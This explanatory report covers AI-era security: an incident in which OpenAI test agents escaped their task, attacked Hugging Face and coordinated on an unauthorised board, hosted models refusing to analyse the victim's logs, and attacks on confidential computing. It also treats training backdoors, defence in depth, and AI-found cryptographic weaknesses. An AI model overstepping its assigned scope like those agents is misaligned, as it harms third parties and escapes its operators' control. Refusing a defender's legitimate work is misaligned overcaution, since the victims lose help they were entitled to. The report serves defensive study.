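The monitoring tool detected the scanning on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the responders correctly identified the test that had caused it. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, so finding the cause seems to have reassured them, even though the agents were scanning a network outside their task.

An alert is more useful if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. For example, an operator could require any test to stop when its agents contact a machine that isn't on the list of assigned targets. Someone outside the team running the test would then decide whether to restart it. The rule needs to be narrow, since a hacking test that stopped at every suspicious command would never finish. It would also spare on-call staff from choosing between halting an expensive run and ignoring something that may be nothing.

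Stopping on 27 June might not have been enough. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. Tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. OpenAI reported that the people in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents communicating with one another. A duty to stop therefore also needs conditions for restarting, such as a full explanation of what the agents did and a test in which someone tries to defeat the repair.

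Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the incident as an operational failure that most security engineers would recognise. In his view, OpenAI put models trained to exploit flaws into an environment that wasn't built for hostile code. He also points out that the clean-up after the first compromise left material that later agents used to regain access. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and has since rebuilt much of the security around its research systems.

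### When AI models refuse to help the victim

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Tom's Hardware, the models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, within the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need one.

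The refusals delayed the investigation of the attack, which was carried out by models that OpenAI had deliberately made less likely to refuse for the test. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. Attackers can run open-weight models, where no provider can block their requests, or steal access to hosted ones. A defender who follows the rules may have to use a weaker model while the attack is still under way.

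The case for refusing is that a provider often can't tell a defender from an attacker. Someone decoding a piece of attack code to see what it stole asks for much the same work as someone who wants to reuse it. Claiming to be a defender proves little, because the spies in the 2025 campaign claimed that too. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its most capable Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and notes that these models have extra safeguards. This is some evidence that the safeguards deter attackers, though it doesn't account for misuse the company failed to detect.

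Hugging Face did not ask providers to remove their safeguards. One compromise is to verify defenders in advance and refuse them less often. Anthropic has such a programme, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own after the attack. This would help companies that enrolled before an incident, but verification that takes days is of little use to a company already under attack. Verification also creates accounts that are worth stealing. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals took a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider could reduce that risk by accepting a verified company's requests only from registered machines, and by allowing analysis of attack code while still refusing to run it against outside systems.

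Neither side of this argument can rely on refusals alone, because a capable open-weight model lets both defenders and attackers work without permission. Refusals by hosted models are most useful while those models are clearly better than the ones anyone can download.

### How much time defenders have

When a developer publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a company needs three days to install fixes. If attackers take ten days to write working attack code, the company finishes a week before they do. If AI shortens their work to one day, the company is exposed for two days each time, even though its staff work as quickly as before.

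Anthropic reports that the criminals it investigated race to exploit newly patched flaws, but it doesn't say how long this takes. It does give times for what happens after entry. In one case, getting from a single token to control of a cloud system took three hours. In another, an attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. These are selected cases, not averages. Still, the three days CISA gave federal agencies to deal with the Ray flaw seems long by comparison, because an intruder who gets in on the first day may be finished by the second.

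Installing patches promptly would not have stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the agents themselves discovered flaws in the company's systems. Attackers exploit such flaws before they are disclosed, so defenders' time to respond starts with the first alarm.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that agents are making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. OpenAI cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion in July, as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain complex operations over long periods. OpenAI argues that the intrusion shows these abilities carry over to real systems.

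That seems right about what is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because the agents in July had unusually favourable conditions. OpenAI had removed safeguards and given them a great deal of computing power. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), a review by the independent evaluator METR found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. A criminal with a smaller budget would get fewer tries. On the other hand, real companies have plenty of forgotten accounts with administrator rights, while a practice network has one only if someone puts it there.

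### A new kind of threat, or the old one at higher speed?

Much of the evidence suggests that AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster. The stages are the same as before. The spies in 2025 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and the July intrusion spread through excessive permissions and badly stored keys. OpenAI writes that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, separation and strong logins remain vital. On this view, a company that had fixed such mistakes would have been much harder to break into, whoever was attacking.

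But a large enough increase in speed can defeat defences that depended on attackers being slow. Many companies have a misconfigured account that no one has exploited because finding it would take a person weeks. Hundreds of agents may find it over a weekend. As Hugging Face put it, "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." The Russian group's self-repairing malware has a similar effect, because adapting to a new detection rule used to take the attackers days of work and may now take only some computing time.

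Agents also share what they learn. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Human gangs share discoveries too, but they have to recruit members and build trust, and their members can't work around the clock. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect attacks by agents to be far harder to detect than traditional ones. They propose decoy systems to attract agents and a standard way for AI providers to report suspicious activity. Such reporting might have helped in July, when each company held part of the evidence, but only if OpenAI had recognised that its earlier alerts were worth sharing.

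The clearest change in kind is in the attacker's identity and goals. Anthropic says investigators can no longer treat sophisticated methods as a sign of a state or a well-funded gang, as they often have, because lone individuals now run campaigns that would have needed a team a year earlier. The July attackers fit none of the usual categories, because they were not after money or intelligence and no person had chosen the victim.

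Using AI agents also makes responsibility harder to assign. Schneier, a security specialist, asks why the government hasn't charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control on the early internet and led to a criminal conviction. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, but OpenAI did not intend the break-in, which would complicate a prosecution. The threat of prosecution can't deter the agents, but it might still make developers more careful about their tests.

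To identify likely attackers, a company usually starts by listing what it has that someone might want to steal. Hugging Face could have listed its users' private models and its own credentials, but it would have had little reason to list the answers to another organisation's test, which some of its users had stored there.

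## Can computation be protected on machines whose operator is not trusted?

The people who stored test answers at Hugging Face relied on that company to keep intruders out, and anyone who rents a computer relies on its operator in the same way. Customers can reduce this dependence by encrypting files in storage and messages in transit, so that a thief who copies them can't read them. But an ordinary processor needs unencrypted data to work on, and whoever controls the machine can read that data from memory while it is being processed.

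Cryptographic methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of the field (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), reports that they slow the work by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which rules them out for conversations with a large model. Confidential computing is much faster. It uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing, so the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. In a 2025 industry survey cited in the same paper, 18% of organisations used it in production and another 57% were testing it.

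### From a measured start to a released key

On servers, the usual unit of protection is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a program called the hypervisor runs many of them on one server. The hypervisor can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used protection systems, are designed to shut it out. A customer who wants to use such a machine goes through five steps before sending any secrets:

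1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the first software it loads. That software takes the fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and so on up to the program that will handle the data. Any change to the software changes its fingerprint.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Hardware also checks which virtual machine owns each block of memory and refuses access to the others.
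3. The customer sends a random number and asks for an attestation, a signed statement of what software the machine is running. The report contains the fingerprints and the random number, which shows that the report is new. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of the expected software, and confirms that the machine's firmware is up to date.
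5. The report also includes the fingerprint of a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The customer uses this key to agree on a shared secret with the virtual machine, then encrypts the data with that secret.

The fifth step ties the report to the connection. Without it, a dishonest operator could show the customer a genuine report from one machine and receive the data on another.

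### One request through a protected machine

Suppose the web shop wants a hosted model to explain the fault in its login code without letting the host see the code. After the checks, the shop encrypts its request and sends it. The operator's network carries only encrypted data, and software inside the confidential virtual machine decrypts it.

The model runs on an accelerator, which needs its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and releases its session keys only after the processor and the GPU both pass attestation. The machine then encrypts the link between the two chips, and the links between GPUs if the model needs several. This protects the model's weights, the request and the reply along this path.

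An administrator who copies the server's memory, or another tenant who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine, should therefore get only encrypted data. The model's owner can also refuse to release the weights to any machine that fails the check.

Confidential computing doesn't make the software inside the protected region safer. If the model server has a flaw that lets strangers run code, an attacker can use it to get inside. A model that someone backdoored before the machine measured it will still pass attestation, because attestation shows which model is running but not whether anyone tampered with it earlier.

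The hardware can stop the operator from reading an agent's prompt, but an agent that follows a planted instruction may still send that prompt to an attacker. The operator can also switch the machine off or deny it computing time. Forough and colleagues point out that even if the contents stay secret, the operator may see which tools an agent calls, when and how often, which can reveal a good deal about a business.

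### Attacks on the protection itself

Researchers broke these protections several times in 2025 and 2026. Some of the attacks need physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) needed control of the server's operating system and equipment to observe the traffic between its processor and memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The researchers obtained a key from a fully updated Intel machine that let them sign false attestations. They could then also pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU work without protection.

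AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no software update can change how its existing chips encrypt memory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another physical attack in September 2026. It uses a device that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. After that one visit, an attacker who controls the host software can do everything else remotely. The memory encryption on these servers keeps data secret but doesn't verify that it is current, so the attacker can make the processor accept an old value as if it were new. The attack works on both manufacturers' systems, and on Intel's it also lets the attacker forge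 an attestation.

The manufacturers' position is defensible for a large cloud provider, which can guard its racks and limit who touches them. But a customer who distrusts the operator is worried about the people who control physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access.

Other attacks need no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge attestations. *SKYFALL* presents a side-channel attack, which recovers secrets from traces that a computation leaves in the hardware. It also needs privileged software on the host, and AMD registered the flaw as CVE-2026-40671. The Hacker News covered both attacks in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud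 Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD can't dismiss them as easily as the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile host. An outsider who breaks into the provider and takes over the host would have the same access as a malicious operator.

An attacker could also divert a customer's connection so that the customer checks a genuine server but encrypts data for a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found the flaw and tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, but none prevented the attack. The flaw affects services including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

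Chuang and colleagues report that some users now also check a machine's location, or accept only particular processors in known buildings. This makes most physical attacks harder, but these users again rely on the building's operator, at least to keep strangers away from the racks.

### What the protection costs

Confidential computing slows most work only slightly. Forough and colleagues cite tests on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in which it reduced throughput by 4–8%, with smaller losses when the GPU handled more requests at once. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, an experimental platform that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, and compares it with giving each agent its own container or virtual machine. The paper reports a loss of less than 3% at one request per second.

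| Measurement | Container | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one agent | 0.03 s | 6.5 s | 18.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Wait for the first piece of a reply | 20 ms | 23 ms | 32 ms | 31 ms |

The wait for a reply grew by more than a third, but the extra nine milliseconds would matter to few users. Start-up time is the larger problem for agents because a platform may create thousands of them on demand. Omega avoids this delay by starting the virtual machine only once. On realistic web tasks, each agent turn took 7% longer in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers.

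These timings leave out some of the work. The prototype ran without its measured start-up and without the hardware barrier that should separate agents from the platform. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though a platform can reuse most of these results. The tests also used a small model on a single GPU, so they provide little evidence about how a model spread over many GPUs would perform.

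Some designs save time by protecting only the most sensitive layers of a model, but this protection can fail badly. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on a widely used shortcut of this kind, which recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

### Why an agent needs more than a protected model

If the web shop's agent looks up an error message with an outside search tool, the query may contain lines of private code, which the hardware running the agent can't protect once they leave the machine. The shop therefore needs an attestation from the tool too, to know what program will receive the data. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't check its output, so even a genuine tool may return false or harmful text.

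An agent's memory needs protection against being replaced with an old copy, as well as against being read. Suppose the agent notes on Monday that it can trust a certain supplier, and on Tuesday that the supplier's account has been stolen. An operator who can't read either note could still restore Monday's copy. Omega numbers each entry with a counter that only goes up, so it can detect an old copy.

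The same questions arise whenever one agent hands a task to another. The shop's agent might pass a task to a testing agent, which passes part of it to a third. Attestations can show what code ran at every step but, as Forough and colleagues note, not whether the last agent did what the shop originally asked.

Omega handles part of this by giving its agents no direct access to the network. Each request to a tool or another agent goes through a controlling program that the agents cannot alter, and this program applies rules the user and developer wrote. The user attests the platform once, and each result after that comes with a signed report covering the model, the agent's code, the rules, the input and the output.

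Bodea and colleagues tested the rules against five kinds of attack, including sending private files to a stranger and buying an item twice. The attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without the rules and never with them, although stopping one kind relied on a person to refuse each suspicious action. The team had written a rule for each attack it planned to test, so the result shows that the platform enforces its rules, but not that a shop owner would think of the right ones.

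The agents also did less useful work. The agent using the best of the three models chose the correct action 99% of the time without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the rules switched on. The rules would also work on ordinary hardware, but confidential hardware adds protection against an operator who wants to change them.

Bodea and colleagues proved mathematically that a valid Omega report comes from a genuine Omega system, but the proof assumes that the hardware's attestations are sound. Omega runs on SEV-SNP, which the attack in *Mior* defeats. Forough and colleagues consider Omega one of the more complete designs, but find that no established system protects an agent from end to end.

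### Training on strangers' machines

Some projects train models on computers that volunteers or paid strangers supply, so that people without a data centre can pool their GPUs. Confidential computing offers limited help here, because each machine's owner has the physical access that the attacks require. The organisers have to check the work instead, and the methods they can use depend on how they divide it among the machines.

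In data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model and trains on different examples. Each calculates gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors, and the group averages them. The organisers can compare the machines' gradients and discard any that look wrong. But a large model doesn't fit on a volunteer's computer.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages, each a group of neighbouring layers, and gives each machine one stage. The first machine processes the text and passes on activations, the numbers used as input to the next stage. The last stage calculates the error, and gradients pass back through the chain. Large projects combine this with data parallelism, using several machines at each stage. A dishonest machine can corrupt the work of every stage after it, and methods that filter gradients before averaging them don't check the data passed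 between stages.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested whether an attacker who controls one stage of a divided model could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. They divided a 1-billion-parameter model into four stages and trained it on conversations about finance. The attacker held the second stage and could not see the model's input or output text.

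The finished model responded safely to 80% of dangerous requests without the trigger, but to only 6% with it. Its results on finance barely changed, so someone watching the usual training measures would have noticed nothing. After further safety training, the model still answered more than 60% of the dangerous requests when they included the trigger. That figure is a share of prompts to one model, so it doesn't show how many backdoors safety training would remove. The same training erased a cruder version of the attack.

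The test used one small model, and the attacker had to know the original model and which layers each stage contained. An attacker could learn both fairly easily in an open project, where participants start from a public model.

### Checking the work between stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a way to catch machines that disrupt this kind of training. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and inspect everything that passes. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average *m* of the activations:

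*m*ₜ = *βm*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*)*h*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ is the average of what the stage's machines sent at step *t*. With *β* set to 0.9, each new step contributes a tenth of the running average. The verifier uses four distance measures to compare each machine's output with the previous value of *m*. It flags a machine if any distance differs from its usual value by more than a threshold, which adjusts during training to keep false alarms rare. The verifier bans a machine after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one, but honest machines can clear an occasional violation from their record. It checks gradients in the same way.

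The team tested SENTINEL against more than 75 attack set-ups. The main tests used 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. SENTINEL found every attacker in 11 of the 12 tests where attackers corrupted activations, but it found none in four of the 12 where they corrupted gradients.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks subtle enough to escape detection do little harm. In those four tests, the model's final error was at most 3.99, compared with 3.82 in normal training, while the worst attack without any defence raised it to 11.76. In a larger test with a 4-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69% of attackers and the error stayed close to normal. Repeating all the work on a second machine would catch every attacker in these tests but halve the speed of training.

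The method assumes that the verifiers, the first and last stages and an initial period of training are honest, and that attackers are a minority at every stage. In the main tests, the team placed exactly two attackers among the eight machines at each of the 16 stages. Real organisers don't know who the attackers are, so they can't spread them evenly like this. If they assigned the same 32 attackers and 96 honest machines at random, there would be a more than 80% chance of attackers making up at least half of the machines in one or more stages. With 13 attackers instead of 32, the chance would be about 6%.

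SENTINEL also doesn't address backdoors. Its mathematical guarantee limits how much an undetected attacker can disturb ordinary training, but the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted hardly disturbed training. Neither team tested SENTINEL against that attack.

### Which work can run there today

Work that uses public data and an openly available model can run almost anywhere, provided someone can check the results. A university that wants to sort a million public web pages could send a sample to two unrelated operators and compare the answers. Urgent work also needs a second operator ready to take over, because attestation cannot prevent the first from shutting down its machines.

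Private data can reasonably go to confidential machines at an established cloud provider if the customer's main worry is a curious employee or another tenant. The web shop's login code can probably run there too. The shop should check the attestation itself and use credentials it can cancel. The same processor in a stranger's garage deserves far less trust because its owner could install a $159 device without being seen.

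Model weights that a state would want to steal should stay on machines controlled by the weights' owner, because a state has the resources to get physical access. For an agent that moves money, a protected machine does little to stop planted text from misleading the agent, so limits on what the agent may do, including where it may send data, matter more than who owns the server.

Training with untrusted participants suits research and open models whose mistakes do little damage. Giving such a model credentials, or relying on it to refuse dangerous requests, is risky because a participant may have trained it to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

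## Do several layers of defence add up to a strong one?

No single protection stops every attacker. Researchers have forged attestations, an attacker got LiteLLM's own release system to sign malicious code, and a passkey doesn't protect an account if the help desk registers a new one for a stranger. Operators therefore combine several controls, an approach called defence in depth, so that one failure isn't enough for an attacker to succeed. How much this helps depends on whether the controls fail independently or together.

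### Eight layers and what each one assumes

Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, divides the security of AI data centres into six layers, one of which covers geopolitical risks such as the choice of country. Dividing it by the routes an attacker might take gives eight parts.

| Layer | Typical measures | What it stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Guards, locked racks, shielding | Theft of disks, planted devices | People with keys are honest |
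| Hardware supply | Tracked deliveries, checks on chips and firmware | Equipment altered before it arrives | The manufacturer and its signing keys are sound |
| Host | Prompt patching, virtual machines | One tenant's code taking over the server | The software that separates tenants has no unknown flaw |
| Network segments | Separate networks with few, filtered links | Lateral movement | No shared service connects the segments |
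| Identity | Passkeys, short-lived tokens | Use of stolen passwords | Account recovery and the login system are secure |
| Software supply | Pinned versions, signatures, a waiting period | Malicious updates | The publisher's release system is clean |
| Monitoring | Logs, alarms, decoys | Attacks that take many steps | Someone responds in time |
| Recovery | Offline backups, replacement keys | Lasting damage, extortion | The backups are clean and the loss is reversible |

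A determined attacker will look for the easiest assumption to break, which is often that the staff are honest. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired among the ways to attack an AI company. It also lists physical attacks, from planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.

Shielding limits the signals that machines give off as they run. Lee describes attackers learning what a processor is doing from its sound, its electromagnetic field or the power its fans use. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the American think tank FAI, finds that current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against this, except in classified facilities.

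Recovery works well against extortion and poorly against theft, since nobody can restore the secrecy of copied weights. Recovery is also harder in AI than in most computing. A company that suspects an intruder in its training cluster has to decide whether to stop a run that occupies thousands of chips. If it goes back to yesterday's saved copy of the model, it needs to know that the intruder hadn't already altered it.

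### Zero trust

Many older networks work like an office building with a guard at the front door and unlocked rooms inside. Ray's makers relied on such a guard when they left out a login. Under zero trust, the system checks every request wherever it comes from, even if the sender is in the same rack. When a model server asks the storage system for a file of weights, the check might go like this:

1. The server proves its identity with its own key. Its network address counts for nothing.
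2. A policy service checks that the server is up to date and running the expected software.
3. The policy service checks that the server's present job needs this particular file.
4. The server receives a token that opens only this file and expires within minutes.

If an intruder on a neighbouring machine requests the weights, the request fails because the intruder has no suitable key and no job that needs them. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary of NIST's draft by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that NIST wants these principles applied to users, devices, workloads and data.

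An intruder who takes over the model server passes all four checks, and so does an agent that follows a planted instruction while using its proper credentials. The policy service also becomes a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can approve every request.

Speed also limits layered defence, because the accelerators in a training run exchange data so fast that checking each message would slow the work badly. FAI warns that monitoring methods suited to ordinary company networks may be infeasible at this volume of data. An operator would more likely check each machine when it joins a job and then treat the whole job as one zone, so an intruder inside that zone would face few further checks.

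### What the arithmetic assumes

Suppose three layers each fail against 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1³, or 0.1%, of attacks.

Layers often share something, such as a login system or a programming library, and a flaw in it can defeat them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *c* is the chance of such a failure, and *q* is the chance that a layer otherwise fails for reasons of its own, the chance that all three fail is

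*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³

If the common cause accounts for 2 percentage points of each layer's 10% chance of failure, *c* is 0.02 and *q* is about 0.082. The chance that all the layers fail is then about 2.05%, about twenty times what it would be if they failed independently.

Skilled attackers break the independence assumption even when the layers share nothing. If nine attackers in ten are amateurs who get through any given layer 2% of the time, and the tenth is an expert who gets through 82% of the time, each layer still fails against 10% of attacks on average. But the first layer stops nearly all the amateurs, so the second mostly faces experts, and the chance that all three layers fail rises from the 0.1% expected under independence to 5.5%.

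| Assumption | All of three layers fail | All of four layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A common cause accounts for 2 of the 10 points | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| One attacker in ten is an expert | 5.5% | 4.5% |

A fourth layer cuts the risk tenfold in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Halving the risk from the common cause to 1 percentage point, without adding a layer, lowers the total risk in the second case from 2.05% to about 1.05%.

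Expert attackers also choose where to attack. They look for a credential that opens two layers, or they attack the controls themselves. In its report on the July intrusion, OpenAI warns that agents may find an environment's only misconfiguration, and that operators should expect attacks on the systems that enforce the rules.

Even if each attempt really has only a 0.1% chance of getting through every layer, a persistent attacker may still succeed, as with prompt injection. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. This figure overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats one failed method, but agents can easily vary their methods.

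The same calculation may understate the danger from an intruder who doesn't have to start again after each failure. An intruder who keeps a foothold behind each layer needs about 10 tries per layer, or 30 altogether, while one who must beat all three layers in a single try needs 1,000 tries on average.

Monitoring helps by cutting such attacks short. If each try has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that gets the intruder thrown out, an attack that needs 1,000 tries has almost no chance of finishing, but one that needs 30 has a 74% chance. If the chance of such an alarm rises to 10% per try, the 30-try attack's chance of finishing falls to 4%.

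### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Most of the layers rely on encryption and digital signatures. An attacker who could forge one widely used kind of signature might be able to publish a malicious update, impersonate a company's server, log in as an administrator and fake an attestation, though guards and offline backups would still work.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency), CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

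The two companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An ordinary software patch can't remove them, so operators have to change the algorithm. The companies also say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and the public faces no immediate threat. They reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them.

They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement includes no estimate of how much computing an attack would need. An operator therefore can't work out from the statement which layers are at risk, or how soon.

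*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, infers from the NSA's guidance that it may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used for signatures and key exchange. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but notes that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still far too slow to use.

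Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed these accounts. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA tells operators in its guidance to remove several methods but does not say that anyone has broken them. The NSA also accepts 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of an established method, as a stopgap. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. The later joint statement is compatible with that view, because a mathematical weakness may still be far from enabling a practical attack.

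### Moving to post-quantum standards

Post-quantum algorithms are meant to withstand a future quantum computer, which could solve the mathematical problems that protect most encrypted connections today. They use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the algorithms don't share the newly found weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these algorithms several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

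Governments had planned a slower move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. NIST now tells organisations to speed up and plans to publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, back the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

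Switching to post-quantum encryption protects only messages sent after the switch. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. A company that sends model weights or customer records between sites should therefore upgrade those links early, since the data may stay valuable for years.

The new standards could become a common cause of failure too. Several of them rely on lattices, a type of mathematical structure that Anthropic examined in papers published on 30 November. Anthropic said its results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside cryptographers and NIST do not consider the work a threat to the standards, and Anthropic says the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work. Yet a model had already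 weakened another post-quantum design, the signature scheme HAWK, in July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK wasn't protecting any production system.

One precaution is to combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Another is to build systems that can change algorithms quickly. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) regards this ability as the real measure of readiness.

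Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one and to take some important systems down while it happens. An operator could reduce that risk by starting with the keys that protect several layers, such as those that sign software updates, and leaving low-value systems until later.

### RAND's five security levels

Knowing that a data centre has eight layers of defence doesn't tell a customer which attackers it can keep out. RAND's 2024 study of model weight security offered a common scale for this. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was for different kinds of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to five tiers of attacker, from hobbyists to the most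 capable states.

A system at SL1 can withstand amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 could plausibly withstand a state that has made the target a top priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since adapted the scale to research secrets, with 44 types of attack and five levels, each of which includes the measures of those below it.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. By July 2026, several groups were writing one. The agenda for a NIST workshop on the subject (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, an SL5 standard from a separate task force and a broader framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

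The most detailed of these texts, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls and is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. NIST's draft is less demanding and voluntary for private companies. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related effort, so an operator could follow the draft fully and still have a weak perimeter.

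RAND is more optimistic about serving models that are already trained. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that operators could build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The SL5 standard has a wider scope that includes training, and its *Open Questions* still include whether uncertainties about the supply of suitable accelerators will be resolved in time.

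Far less is public about which level the laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the laboratories' levels were not publicly stated anywhere, and the speaker could offer only a personal estimate. OpenAI's plan after the July intrusion lists many measures but doesn't give a level either. A stated level would also need an outside check, since a company has a reason to overrate itself.

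### Limiting how much data can leave

The size of model weights helps defenders. IAPS notes that weights can run to terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to remove unnoticed. An operator can take advantage of this by slowing the outgoing connection.

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, transferring it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the defenders much more time to notice.

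An intruder who gains the right permissions can change a limit set in software. *Security Architecture*, part of the SL5 standard, therefore calls for a physical limit on link speed at the edge of the area that holds the weights, so that it works even if other measures fail. Such a limit is unusually independent of the other layers, because neither a stolen administrator password nor a forged signature can make the link faster.

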